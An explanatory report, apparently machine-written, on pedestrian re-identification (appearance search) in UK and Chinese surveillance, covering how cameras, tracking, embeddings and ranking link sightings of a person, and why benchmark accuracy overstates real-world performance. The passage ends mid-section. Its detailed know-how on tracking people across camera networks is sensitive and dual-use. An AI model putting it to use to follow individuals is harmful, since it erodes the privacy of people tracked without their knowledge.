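# Pedestrian re-identification for surveillance in the United Kingdom and China

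## What pedestrian re-identification is and how it differs from facial recognition

Pedestrian re-identification, or re-ID, is the computer vision task of recognising the same person in footage from different cameras, or from one camera at different times. The software usually relies on clothing, build, gait and carried items, and it needs no information about the person's identity. In police and commercial products, the technique is mostly called "appearance search".

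An investigator might want to know where a person in a red jacket went after walking out of view of a camera outside a railway station at 3.10 pm. Forty other cameras cover the platforms, shops and streets nearby. The investigator selects an image of the person from the station footage, which researchers call the query. The pictures of every passer-by recorded by the other forty cameras that afternoon form the gallery. Software ranks the gallery by similarity to the query, and the investigator works down from the top, deciding which pictures show the same person. The fourth might show the person at a bus stop at 3.22 and the ninth in a shopping centre at 3.40. The investigator would then know the person's route and when they were at each place, but not their name.

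*Person Re-identification* (Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann, 2016), a survey of the early research, points out that a practical system has to detect the people in each frame and track each of them through one camera's view before it can retrieve matches from the other cameras. Most re-ID papers deal only with retrieval, and start from pictures that a human or a separate detection program has already cropped around each person. A police force that buys a product needs all three steps to work.

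The term "re-identification" comes from philosophy. Alvin Plantinga wrote in 1961 that to re-identify a thing is to identify it as "numerically" the same thing one met before, meaning the same object and not just a similar one. Zheng and colleagues connect this with Leibniz's law, the principle that two separate things cannot have all their properties in common. But a camera records only a few properties, and two pupils in the same school uniform share nearly all of them, so re-ID software can only infer from similarity that two images show the same person. Wojciech Zajdel, Zoran Zivkovic and Ben Kröse of the University of Amsterdam brought the term into computer vision in 2005, in a paper about recognising people who leave a camera's view and return.

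### Names and links

Facial recognition also compares pictures by similarity, but it compares them with pictures of people who have already been identified. As Gentile explains in *Does Big Brother Exist?*, a chapter on the technology and the law in the United Kingdom, the software turns a face into a mathematical representation and compares that with the representations of known faces in a database. A correct match therefore produces a name.

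The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes two main ways British police use the technology. Retrospective facial recognition starts with footage of a past event. Officers take a suspect's face from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media, and a system compares it with custody photographs in the shared Police National Database. The system returns a list of the most similar faces. A trained operator decides whether any is a match, and an investigating officer then makes further checks. Every force in England and Wales uses this method, and together they run thousands of searches a month.

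Before a live facial recognition operation, officers draw up a watchlist of people the police or the courts are looking for. A camera on a van or lamp post films the street, and the system compares each passing face with the watchlist. When it finds a possible match, it alerts an officer, who looks at the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. At least 13 forces had used live facial recognition by December 2025. The Home Office also lists a third type, a phone app that officers in South Wales and Gwent can use to photograph someone who cannot or will not give their name. Like the other types, it compares the person's face with known faces.

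Re-ID searches a gallery of footage of strangers rather than a database of known people, so a correct match can establish only that two sightings are of the same stranger. It can still use faces, since a program could compare unnamed faces across the forty cameras without consulting any database. In practice, re-ID mostly compares bodies, because street cameras capture plenty of those, while database searches mostly compare faces because that is what police databases hold.

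The two technologies also differ in what they store. According to the Home Office, a live facial recognition system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who is not on the watchlist. It can do this because the police have already decided whom to look for. A re-ID search of an afternoon's footage needs pictures of everyone who passed that afternoon, because nobody knew at the time who would later be of interest.

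Researchers do not always keep to this division. In a 2019 Biometric Update article, *Personal re-identification innovation could extend camera tracking beyond facial biometrics*, Jimin Xiao of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China gave the example of airport cameras that identify a known terrorist on arrival. Such a system would check people against a watchlist by their bodies instead of their faces. It would work only if the authorities already had a named picture of the terrorist that resembled how he looked on the day, which in most cases means a very recent picture in the same clothes.

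### How one name spreads along a chain

A person who is unnamed in a re-ID search may later be identified. Suppose someone in a red jacket enters a shop at 3.45 and the camera above the till records their face from two metres away. The investigator runs a retrospective facial recognition search on that frame and gets a name. The name now applies to every sighting in the chain, including those at the bus stop and the station, where the face was never visible, and any from before anybody had reason to look for the person. The name could also come from a bank card payment at the till, a registered travel card used at a ticket barrier, or a police officer who stops the person and asks.

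Mistakes carry along the chain in the same way. An investigator who wrongly links the bus stop sighting to the station sighting will attach the name to a stranger's journey. Longer chains are more likely to contain a mistake. If each link has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of six links has only about a 53% chance of being right throughout (0.9⁶). The 90% figure is invented for illustration, but the calculation shows why a sound facial match at one end of a chain is weak evidence of who is at the other end.

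### The same afternoon, or next month

All of this assumes that the person keeps the red jacket on. Researchers call this short-term re-ID, where the person wears the same clothes and the sightings normally fall within one day. Even then, matching is hard, and Zheng and colleagues name changes of lighting, pose and viewpoint as the main difficulty. A jacket that is bright red in sunlight may look brown under a street lamp, and a rucksack may cover most of it from behind.

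Long-term re-ID, which researchers also call cloth-changing re-ID, means finding the same person after days or months, in different clothes. Clothing can mislead a system doing this, because the best match in Tuesday's footage for someone who wore a red jacket on Monday is quite likely to be somebody else in a red jacket. The system therefore has to rely on traits such as body shape, gait, hair and, where it is visible, the face. These are harder to extract from ordinary street footage than clothing is, and they are closer to the bodily traits that the law treats as biometric data.

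Short-term re-ID loses track of a person who goes home and changes clothes, so the operator has to start again the next morning. A long-term system that worked well would let the operator keep following the person from day to day, and sooner or later most people pass a till or ticket barrier that can link them to a name. Many arguments about re-ID go wrong because the two sides have different kinds of system in mind.

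Privacy lawyers use "re-identification" differently, to mean undoing the anonymisation of data. An example is taking hospital records without names and working out whose they are by comparing dates of birth and postcodes with another list. In the United Kingdom, section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to do this knowingly or recklessly without the consent of the organisation that removed the identities. Linking two pictures of a red jacket is not re-identification in this sense, although putting a name to a chain of unnamed sightings resembles it.

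### Why operators want it

The first reason is that many cameras do not record usable faces. Xiao told the news service of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, in remarks reproduced by Biometric Update, that facial recognition needs very clear features, which many surveillance cameras do not capture, but that the whole body is often visible. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software*, an analysis of about 76,000 Chinese procurement notices, found that the most common cameras for covering public areas have a resolution of 2 to 4 megapixels. A typical 2-megapixel image is 1,920 pixels wide, so if it covers 30 metres of street, each metre gets about 64 pixels. A face is then about ten pixels wide, too blurred to recognise, while a standing adult is more than a hundred pixels tall, enough to show a red jacket, dark trousers and a bag.

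People also turn away from cameras, look down at their phones and wear masks and hoods. Partial covering may be a smaller obstacle than having only the back of a head to work with, where better face matching doesn't help. Gentile writes that the software can usually still match a face behind a cap or glasses, but relies on the website of a camera supplier, which has an interest in saying so.

The second reason is the labour of searching footage by hand. Two hours of footage from each of forty cameras comes to eighty hours, which is two working weeks for one person watching at normal speed. Zheng and colleagues say the field exists partly because this manual searching is expensive. The Metropolitan Police have made a similar case for facial recognition. According to Gentile, they observed that many manhunts for people wanted for murder and other very serious offences take hundreds of hours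 of officers' and staff time. The Home Office, in *Police use of facial recognition*, says a traditional search for a suspect takes two weeks or more on average, compared with hours or minutes using the software. Those figures are illustrative and apply to facial recognition. Re-ID would save time at a different stage, when the police have footage of a suspect but do not know where the person came from or went.

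### How many cameras there are

The size of the potential gallery depends on the number of cameras, which nobody has properly counted in either country. The most recent national estimate for the United Kingdom is 21.1 million cameras. It comes from research by Anekanta Consulting for the British Security Industry Association, the trade body for firms that sell and install such equipment, which released it in May 2022. In *BSIA's Bigger Picture report underlines growing use of video surveillance*, Moore (2022) compares the estimate with six million in 2013 and adds that public bodies own only a very small share. *Watching You, Funded by You*, published by the consumer technology website Comparitech in May 2026, still relies on the same estimate.

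Other figures are far lower. The Scottish Government's *Public space CCTV* treats the exact number as unknown and cites one security company's estimate of 7.3 million for 2022. About a decade earlier, Gerrard and Thompson counted cameras in Cheshire and scaled up to the whole country. Their total, which Security Buyer reproduces, was 1.85 million, of which only 33,433 were publicly owned and another 115,000 were on public transport. The rise from under two million to six million within a few years more likely reflects a change of method than a wave of installation, and the later jump to 21 million may also be partly due to method. The evidence reasonably supports a figure between seven and 21 million.

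The count of cameras run by public bodies is more reliable, because Comparitech obtained it through freedom of information requests. English councils run 1.9 cameras per 1,000 people and Scottish councils 3.6. The police forces that answered reported about 130,000 cameras, but many of these are not street cameras. About 26,500 of the Metropolitan Police's 31,077 are body-worn cameras.

Estimates of the number of surveillance cameras in China are in the hundreds of millions. A December 2025 CNN story, carried by the television station KION, noted the lack of comprehensive statistics and cited an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report with estimates of up to 600 million. Chinascope's *626 Million Surveillance Cameras Are All over China* attributes a lower figure of 540 million to the market research firm IHS Markit, which projected in 2019 that China would have 54 per cent of the world's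 roughly one billion cameras by the end of 2021. *Is China's facial recognition data for sale?* (Laszczak, 2025) gives a figure of over 700 million.

The 700 million figure is somewhat doubtful. Comparitech's *The world's most surveilled cities* also gives it, alongside IHS Markit's world total of one billion, but that would put China's share at 70 per cent, and IHS Markit projected 54 per cent. Comparitech then assumes the 700 million cameras are spread evenly across the population to get a figure for each Chinese city, so its 15,065,778 cameras for Shanghai is a calculation rather than a count. Counting only public spaces, Pinghan Liang of Sun Yat-sen University estimates about 200 million cameras by 2018 in the University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety*. One can safely say only that China has several hundred million cameras.

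### Why compare these two countries

Writers on surveillance often pair the United Kingdom with China. Gentile repeats the claim that the United Kingdom has more cameras per citizen than any country apart from China, but this goes back to a 2019 magazine article and a total of six million cameras. London comes twelfth in Comparitech's ranking of cities by public cameras, behind cities in India, Pakistan, South Korea and Russia, among others. The two countries are close when both public and private cameras are counted. The United Kingdom has about 315 per 1,000 people, on the trade body's estimate, and China has between roughly 370 and 490.

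A better reason to compare the two countries is that they handle footage differently. In China the state has networked much of it. A Radio Free Asia report of April 2026, as summarised by Chinascope, described Skynet, which connects cameras on roads and in public spaces to the police, and Sharp Eyes, which extends the network into villages. In the United Kingdom most cameras belong to shops, offices and householders, and the police usually collect recordings from them after a crime. A British investigator looking for the red jacket may have to visit each owner to assemble the gallery, while a Chinese investigator may find much of it already in place, which makes the same matching software much more useful in China.

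Both countries are now adding search to cameras that used to only record. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarises a May 2026 Financial Times investigation, reports that Chinese local authorities are fitting millions of old cameras with computer vision and language models. The British examples are much smaller. North Tyneside Council is installing 200 cameras that it expects will let the police find footage from a description of a suspect or vehicle. Comparitech counts them as facial recognition cameras, though a search by description is closer to appearance search. The same confusion appears in much of the public record in both countries.

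## How a system matches a person across cameras

By the time the investigator selects a picture of the person in the red jacket, the software has usually found the people in the footage from the forty cameras, followed each of them through each camera's view, and reduced each passage to a list of numbers. The search only compares these lists. A person the software missed earlier is not in the gallery, so no later step can find them.

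### Finding people and following them

The system first looks for people in a frame of video. A detector draws a rectangle around each person it finds and gives each rectangle a confidence score. Ming, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning-based person re-identification methods*, name YOLO, SSD and Fast R-CNN as accurate programs for this. All three are general object detectors that also find cars and dogs.

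The installer sets a threshold for the detector's score. If it is too low, mannequins and coats on hooks end up in the gallery, and if it is too high, the detector misses people who are partly hidden, such as someone half behind a bus shelter. The detector may also draw a single rectangle around two people walking arm in arm, or capture only the head and shoulders of someone behind a parked car.

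Automatic cropping made matching less accurate in tests reported by Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017) in *Re-ranking Person Re-identification with k-reciprocal Encoding*. They ran the same matching methods on two sets of pictures from a Hong Kong campus, one cropped by hand and one by a detector. A method based on colour and texture put the right person first in 49.7% of searches with the hand-cropped pictures and 44.6% with the automatic ones. A neural network fell from 61.7% to 58.9%. Detectors have improved since, but the comparison covers only people the detector found, so the people it missed do not lower these scores.

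Tracking then joins the rectangles from successive frames into tracks, each of which should hold all the pictures of one person during one pass through the camera's view. SORT, a simple and widely used tracker, uses each person's recent movement to predict where their rectangle will be in the next frame, then matches the predictions to the new rectangles for the best overall fit. *FC-Track* (Ju, Zhao and Namiki, 2026) describes two well-known refinements. DeepSORT also compares what people look like, which helps when somebody passes behind a pillar. ByteTrack keeps low-scoring rectangles that other trackers throw away, since a low score often just means that the person is partly hidden.

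A track breaks when the detector loses someone for longer than the tracker waits. *Geometry Beats Estimated Depth* (2026) describes a repair that joins two fragments if the second starts soon after the first ends, and close to where the person would have been if they had kept moving at the same speed. A broken track is mostly a nuisance for re-ID, because both fragments go into the gallery and a search can find either.

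It is worse when a track jumps to another person. When two people cross in front of the camera, their rectangles can overlap and their labels can get swapped. Ju and colleagues note that the mistake often persists in later frames. A search that correctly finds the red jacket at the start of such a track will then lead the investigator to a different person at the end of it. Their program stops updating its record of a person's appearance while rectangles overlap, and uses the older record to correct swapped labels. It still made 837 switches on one standard set of test videos. On a more crowded set, it processed 0.6 frames a second on one graphics card, while a typical camera records about 25.

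Similar clothing makes matching harder. Siv, Mancas and Gosselin (2026), in *Persistent Identity in Person Tracking*, used six clips of basketball, football and volleyball, in which teammates wear the same kit, and supplied the rectangles themselves so that detection errors could not affect the results. In 69 cases, a player left the picture for at least a second and came back. With a simple matching rule, the player's old label ended up on somebody else in 32 of these cases. A stricter rule cut this to 10, but the cases in which the player had no lasting label to recover rose from two to 15. The researchers also tried starting a new record only when the body was visible from shoulders to ankles, but wrongly labelled sightings rose from 3,793 to 4,543.

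### Turning a picture into numbers

Next, the system takes a picture from the track, resizes it to a standard size, often 256 by 128 pixels, and passes it through a neural network. The network outputs the embedding, a list of about a hundred to several thousand numbers. The list is useful only because pictures of the same person tend to give similar lists. Usually no single number in it stands for a trait such as "red" or "tall".

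A track may hold dozens of pictures. Some systems average their embeddings, while Siv and colleagues keep up to nine for each person, some old and some recent, and use whichever fits best. Either way, a picture of the wrong person corrupts the record. For example, if the track jumped from the person in the red jacket to a man in a blue coat, the average describes neither of them.

The network also processes the rest of the rectangle, including the pavement and the shopfront. In *Person Re-Identification* (2022), written for a course at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, Chasmai and Banerjee blacked out the backgrounds of their test pictures and reran several published models. One model that had ranked the right person first in every search did so in 78.6% of searches without the backgrounds. The dataset was small, and part of the drop may be because blacked-out pictures look unlike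 anything in the training data. But if the models do rely on the background, they will overestimate the similarity of two strangers in front of the same shop window.

### Storing, comparing and ranking

The system stores each embedding in an index, usually with the camera and the time. Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025) note in *Emergent AI Surveillance* that in most such systems nothing is searchable until its embedding is in the index, so this step is a natural place to control what an operator can find.

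Storage is little obstacle. *FM-ReID* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly long embedding of 4,608 numbers. If 500 people an hour pass each of the forty cameras for four hours, the index holds 80,000 entries. At four bytes per number, they take up about 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. It is harder to decide how far back to search, because every extra hour of footage adds more people in similar clothes. *Measuring the Temporal Behavior of Real-World Person Re-Identification* (2018) raises the question of whether old entries should drop out of the ranking, or whether a very good match from long ago should stay beside weaker recent ones.

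The query picture goes through the same network, and the system compares its embedding with those in the index. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, g) = (q · g) / (‖q‖ ‖g‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. With lists of only three numbers, q = (1, 2, 2) and g = (2, 1, 2), the top is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Both arrows have length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. Arrows that point the same way score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0.

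Many systems first scale every arrow to length 1. The straight-line distance d between the tips of two arrows then satisfies d² = 2 − 2 cos(q, g), so sorting by smallest distance gives the same ranking as sorting by largest similarity.

Some networks take two pictures at once and compute how alike they are. In *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2017), Hermans, Beyer and Leibe explain that this takes too much computation for searching, because the query would have to go through the network again with every picture in the gallery. With embeddings, the 80,000 gallery pictures go through once, and each search needs only 80,000 short calculations. For much larger galleries, Zheng and colleagues recommend indexing and hashing, which group or shorten the embeddings so that the system can skip most of the comparisons, though it will occasionally skip the correct match.

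The result is the gallery sorted by similarity. Some picture always ranks first, even if the person in the red jacket never passed any of the other cameras. *Benchmarking person re-identification datasets and approaches for practical real-world implementations* (2022) points out that the person's absence is normal in a live search, because they are unlikely to be in any given short clip from any given camera. A similarity of 0.89 does not mean an 89% chance of a match. A supplier can hide results below a cut-off, but a cut-off that removes most strangers will also remove some true matches.

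Finally, an operator looks at the top pictures and accepts or rejects them. *Operator-in-the-Loop Deep Sequential Multi-camera Feature Fusion for Person Re-identification* (2018) describes a system that returns one ranked list per camera. The operator must check every list, since the same person normally appears on several cameras. The paper proposes feeding each confirmed sighting into the next search, so that a back view from one camera can help find a back view on another. If the operator confirms a sighting by mistake, later searches would presumably favour the wrong person.

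The operator's job is also hard because the software has already picked out the people who look similar. The operator might, for example, have to choose between eight people in red jackets, each about a hundred pixels tall.

### What training does to the embeddings

Nobody gives the network rules about jackets. Researchers give it pictures with labels showing which ones are of the same person, and a training program adjusts the network's internal settings until the embeddings come out as they should. Much of the field uses a formula called the triplet loss for this. A triplet consists of an anchor a, which is a picture of some person, a positive p, which is another picture of the same person, and a negative n, which is a picture of somebody else. The loss is

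L = max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin that the researchers choose in advance. Suppose d(a,p) = 0.8, d(a,n) = 0.9 and m = 0.3. The loss is then 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.2. The network has already placed the right person closer than the stranger, so a search would have ranked these two pictures correctly. But the gap is only 0.1 and the formula demands 0.3. Training therefore changes the settings slightly, so that the two pictures of the same person move together, the stranger moves away, or both. Once the stranger is at 1.1, with the positive still at 0.8, the loss is zero and this triplet has no further effect.

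After training on many thousands of triplets, the network places each person's pictures in a cluster. Hermans and colleagues stress that these pictures only need to be closer to each other than to anyone else's, so they do not have to shrink to a single point. The hope is that the network will also form clusters for people who were not in the training data. This is what matters in practice, since the person in the red jacket was almost certainly not in that data.

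Most triplets contribute little to training. The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of pictures, and the network soon gets the easy ones right, such as those with one person in red and another in green. But if researchers train only on the hardest triplets, unusual pictures appear disproportionately often, and the network fails to learn what is normal. Hermans and colleagues found a simple compromise. They drew small random batches, which in one of their main experiments contained 18 people with four pictures each. For every picture in a batch, they formed a triplet using the most distant picture of the same person and the closest picture of somebody else in that batch.

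Many systems also use an identity loss, which trains the network to sort the training pictures by person. After training, developers remove the sorting layer and use the output of the layer before it as the embedding, according to *A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues still combine the two losses in their 2026 system.

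Neither formula specifies which features the network should use, so it learns whatever separates the people in the training pictures. If each person wears the same clothes in all their pictures, clothing separates them very well, and learning the shape of their shoulders adds little. This is probably the main reason such a system fails after a change of clothes.

### Scoring a ranking

Researchers test a system on a gallery of pictures in which they already know each person's identity. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top picture shows the right person. Mean average precision, or mAP, also reflects how high the other correct pictures rank in the list.

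Suppose the gallery holds three pictures of the person in the red jacket, and the system ranks them first, fourth and fifth. At each true match, the researcher works out what share of the pictures so far were correct, which is one out of one, then two out of four, then three out of five. The average precision for this query is (1 + 2/4 + 3/5)/3 = 0.70, and the mean over all queries is the mean average precision (mAP). Rank-1 counts the query as a full success, even though the investigator has to look through two wrong pictures to find the other sightings.

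Another system might rank the same three pictures second, third and fourth. This counts as a complete failure under Rank-1, and the average precision is slightly lower, at 0.64. But an investigator who looks at the first four pictures would find all three sightings, compared with only two from the first system. *Benchmarking person re-identification datasets and approaches for practical real-world implementations* notes that a very high Rank-1 accuracy is not essential when an operator checks the list. Rank-1 accuracy matters much more if a system acts on its first result automatically. mAP is a better guide than Rank-1 for reconstructing a route.

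In their usual form, both scores require a true match, so they do not measure how a system behaves when the person is absent. Test footage can at least include people who have no match. *A Systematic Evaluation and Benchmark for Person Re-Identification* (2016) uses airport recordings in which software did all the detection and tracking, and many people had no match on another camera.

### Using travel times and mutual neighbours

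A system can use the camera and the time to rule out many candidates before it compares clothing. Some rules are absolute. *On-the-Fly Homographies Calibration for Multi-Camera Tracking* (2026) never merges two tracks that one camera recorded at the same moment, because nobody can be in two places at once. Other rules depend on how long people take to walk from one camera to the next.

Wang, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial-Temporal Person Re-identification*, estimated how likely each time gap between two cameras was, using pairs of pictures known to show the same person. For each pair of cameras, they counted how often each time gap occurred and smoothed the counts into a curve. On the Duke University campus, some curves had several peaks because several paths connected the cameras. Combining the likelihood of the time gap with visual similarity raised rank-1 accuracy from 91.2% to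 98.1% on the Market-1501 dataset and from 83.8% to 94.4% on the Duke footage.

Those are large gains from information that surveillance systems normally record anyway. But the Market-1501 pictures come from six cameras outside one supermarket, where the walk between cameras is short and predictable. In a city centre, travel times vary more because people can take a bus or taxi, or stop at a café. Some routes also have very little data. *Object Re-identification via Spatial-temporal Fusion Networks and Causal Identity Matching* (2024) shows one pair of cameras with 143 known matches and another with only five, which give little basis for estimating a normal travel time. *Learning Instance-level Spatial-Temporal Patterns for Person Re-identification* (2021) adds that the likely travel time depends heavily on which way the person was walking, which a single curve for each pair of cameras ignores.

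Wang and colleagues also saw that multiplying visual similarity by the likelihood of the time gap can produce the wrong ranking when someone, such as a thief, walks faster than other people. Suppose the thief's picture has a visual similarity of 0.9, but the time gap is so short that its likelihood is only 0.01. A stranger's picture has a similarity of 0.3 and a likelihood of 0.1. The products are 0.009 for the thief and 0.03 for the stranger, so the stranger ranks higher.

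They pass both figures through a curve, f(x) = 1/(1 + λe^(−γx)), before multiplying, so that an unusual travel time can no longer reduce a score to almost zero. With the settings they report (γ = 5 for both figures, λ = 1 for similarity and 2 for time), the thief scores 0.34 and the stranger 0.37. This nearly closes the gap, but the stranger still ranks first. Travel times therefore help least with people who run, take a taxi or hide for an hour, whom the police have particular reason to look for.

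Re-ranking, by contrast, needs only the pictures. In the method of Zhong and colleagues, the system takes the 20 gallery pictures most similar to the query and checks whether the query is also among the 20 closest to each of them. If so, the two are mutual neighbours. A picture of a stranger in a dark coat may resemble the query but have 20 closer neighbours of its own, so it is not a mutual neighbour. The system then compares the sets of mutual neighbours that two pictures have. If the query has 10, a candidate has 8 and they share 6, the two sets contain 12 different pictures, and the Jaccard distance between them is 1 − 6/12 = 0.5. The final ranking weights this distance at 70% and the original distance at 30%.

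On Market-1501, this method raised one neural network's mAP from 46.0% to 59.9%, but its Rank-1 accuracy only from 72.5% to 74.9%. It mainly moves further images of a person up the ranking when the system has already found that person. It made almost no difference in a test where the gallery held just one true match for each query, because there were no other images of the person to support that match. It is still the standard method that needs no extra training, according to Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026) in *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*. They add that such methods cannot recover a match that the embedding has missed entirely, and that a change of clothes disrupts the neighbourhoods the methods depend on.

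### From colour counts to image-text models

Researchers have used travel times to match sightings across cameras from the start. Zheng and colleagues trace the field to research on tracking objects across several cameras, particularly a 1997 method by Huang and Russell that combined colour, size, speed and time of observation. Re-ID became a separate subject in 2006, when Gheissari and colleagues matched people by appearance alone in footage of 44 people from three cameras.

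For the next eight years or so, researchers designed the features by hand. A typical program cut the picture into horizontal strips, counted the pixels of each colour in each strip, and added measurements of texture, which can distinguish a checked shirt from a plain one. A second program learned from examples how much weight to give each difference between two pictures. These methods worked poorly when the light changed, because that altered the colour counts.

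In 2014 two groups applied convolutional neural networks to re-identification. Such a network learns small filters from training pictures and slides them over each new picture, detecting edges and patches of colour first and then larger patterns. By 2017 these networks performed much better than hand-made features.

A summary of the whole picture can lose a small detail such as a badge or a pair of white shoes. The 2018 Part-based Convolutional Baseline (PCB) therefore divided the network's output into six horizontal stripes and trained a separate classifier on each. Asperti and colleagues describe it as the starting point for many later systems. PCB works as long as the head is in the top stripe and the feet are in the bottom one. When the detector cuts off someone's legs, the stripes no longer line up with the same parts of the body.

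Transformers, first developed for language, divide a picture into small patches and relate each patch to all the others, so the network can connect a strap on the shoulder with a bag at the hip. TransReID brought them into re-identification in 2021. CLIP-ReID followed in 2023, building on CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions by training on 400 million examples taken from websites, according to *FlexiReID* (2025). During training, CLIP-ReID learns a kind of artificial description for each person, which helps to shape the image embeddings. The search still compares one picture with another.

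The newest systems start from general vision models already trained on enormous collections of pictures. FM-ReID, by Li and colleagues, uses DINOv3, which was trained without labels. It adds five small learned components that compete for patches of the picture. One might specialise in a panda's ears and another in the wider body. Patches that go to none of the components are left out of these detailed descriptions. The system joins the five descriptions to one of the whole picture, giving 4,608 numbers in total. The researchers trained versions for people, vehicles, fish and other animals, so nothing in the design is specific to pedestrians. On MSMT17, a large dataset from fifteen campus cameras, they report an mAP of 79.8%, against 73.4% for CLIP-ReID, 67.4% for TransReID and 40.4% for PCB.

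Among the leading methods for matching people who have changed their clothes, SapiensID handles faces and bodies in one model, while DIFFER tries to separate a person's identity from their clothing. In November 2026 Dominguez-Dager and colleagues combined the two with a vision-language model, a general-purpose program that can process several pictures together with written instructions. Comparing the query with an entire gallery this way would take too much computing, so each specialist model selects its eight best candidates and the vision-language model ranks the merged list. It had no special training in re-ID, yet it raised Rank-1 accuracy from an average of 51.4% for the better specialist to 64.4%. The test covered 22 people in one office over seven months, in pictures sharp enough to show faces, so its conditions were very different from those of a street camera.

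Even with a short list, the general model used almost all of the computing. The researchers therefore ran it only when the two specialist models ranked different people first, which cut its use by 40%. This rule depends on whether two gallery pictures show the same person, and the researchers assumed that every gallery picture already had an identity label. An investigator with an afternoon of street footage has no such labels, and would probably have to run the general model for every query.

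## How often the match is wrong

On Market-1501, the most widely used benchmark, the leading systems now rank the right person first in about 96% of searches. Li and colleagues report a Rank-1 accuracy of 96.1% and an mAP of 92.3% for FM-ReID, and *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports 96.5% and 92.5% for another recent system. PCB, the 2018 stripe-based network, had already reached 93.8% Rank-1 accuracy, so the share of searches that rank the wrong person first has fallen by less than half in eight years. Asperti and colleagues consider the benchmarks "almost saturated".

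Searching street footage is a much harder task than the one these scores measure.

### Small galleries and familiar cameras

*Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (Fauzan, Doan and colleagues, 2026) examines the Market-1501 test, whose gallery holds 15,913 pictures. About 2,800 of them are distractors that match no query, and the rest show some 750 people. The forty street cameras in the red-jacket example would record 80,000 tracks in four hours, possibly of more than ten thousand people. A gallery with that many strangers is far more likely to include someone whose jacket, build and bag resemble those of the person sought.

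Each benchmark query also normally has a true match, unlike many real searches. The same six cameras filmed the training and test pictures, although the two sets show different people. The network can therefore learn how those cameras render red, where shadows fall in their views and what stands in the background, but a police force that buys the software will run it on other cameras.

Asperti and colleagues add that the Market-1501 and Duke pictures come from short recordings on university campuses, in which people wear the same clothes throughout. Accuracy can fall sharply when people change clothes. In *MEVID* (2022), a video benchmark, the best Rank-1 accuracy was 56.6% for people in the same outfit and about 5% for people in a different one.

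Scoring rules can also overstate a system's accuracy. Market-1501's rules exclude pictures of the right person from the query's own camera but keep that camera's pictures of everybody else. Every picture from that camera that counts is therefore a wrong answer, so a program can raise its score by ranking all the camera's pictures lower. Fauzan and colleagues tested a student project that appeared to gain 2.30 points of mAP by using camera and time information. Ranking pictures from the query's camera lower, with no learning, produced 2.19 of those points. In a real investigation this would do harm, because people often walk back past the same camera and the system would push those sightings down the list.

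### What happens on new cameras

Researchers measure the effect of unfamiliar cameras by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues (2024) did this with the model CLIP-ReID in *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire*. They used four existing datasets and their own new dataset, IUST_PersonReId, which shows 1,847 people at a university, two shops and a mosque in Iran and at a religious procession in Iraq. The table compares the model's Rank-1 accuracy after training on Market-1501 with its accuracy after training on footage from the test cameras.

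| Test footage | Trained on Market-1501 | Trained on the test cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 (Beijing campus) | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| DESTRE-P (campuses in Portugal and India) | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Duke (US campus) | 69.3% | 90.6% |
| MSMT17 (campus, 15 cameras) | 50.1% | 88.8% |
| IUST_PersonReId (Iran and Iraq) | 12.1% | 61.4% |

A model that is right in 95% of searches on the cameras it was trained on is right in 50% on another campus and 12% in Iran and Iraq. The Iranian and Iraqi footage is hard in itself, since even a model trained on it is right in only 61% of searches. The further drop to 12% comes from training on footage from elsewhere.

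The scores for whole rankings fall further than Rank-1. On MSMT17, the mAP of the model trained on Market-1501 was only 23.5%.

More varied training footage helps somewhat. In *Person Re-ID in 2025*, a comparison of 11 models on nine datasets, Balasubramanian (2026) tested a version of CLIP-ReID trained on MSMT17, which covers indoor and outdoor scenes in different weather. Its mAP was 66% on MSMT17, 51% on Market-1501 and 39% on GRID, a set of blurry pictures from eight cameras in an underground station. On the Iranian and Iraqi footage it was 14%. OSNet, a much smaller network, scored 84% on Market-1501 but 3% on MSMT17. Balasubramanian, who works for a computer vision company, takes this as a sign that the network had learned the peculiarities of one dataset.

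Some researchers design methods for cameras the network has never seen, and train them on several datasets at once. *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (2025) surveys these methods. The best Rank-1 accuracy it lists on Market-1501 for models not trained on that dataset is about 91%, close to the scores of models that were. On MSMT17, the best is only 57.8%, with an mAP of 27.8%, compared with 91.3% and 79.8% for FM-ReID after training on MSMT17. Part of that gap is due to the older and smaller networks in the survey. The survey also shows that one method gives more weight to the background than to the person in some MSMT17 pictures, the same weakness that appeared when researchers blacked out the backgrounds.

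The best methods in the survey reach a Rank-1 accuracy of about 60% on images from the underground station and 88% on images from an airport arrivals hall. But the airport set contains only 119 people, so there are few others to mistake for the right person.

A supplier can also adapt a model to a new site without labelling pictures from it. The method in *Confidence-Guided Pseudo-Label Refinement for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Person Re-Identification* (2026) starts with a model trained on labelled pictures and continues training it on unlabelled ones from the new cameras. Such methods typically group pictures with similar embeddings and treat each group as one person. If a group mixes two people in red jackets, training pulls their embeddings closer together, making the two harder to distinguish. Asperti and colleagues regard such faulty groups as the main unsolved difficulty. To measure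 the adapted model's accuracy, somebody still has to label a sample of footage from the site and test the model on it.

### A million tracks or five thousand

Rank-1 and mAP do not measure how many strangers a system will report as matches in a search of a given size. That number depends on the false-match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that score high enough in similarity for the system to report a match. The following example uses invented rates.

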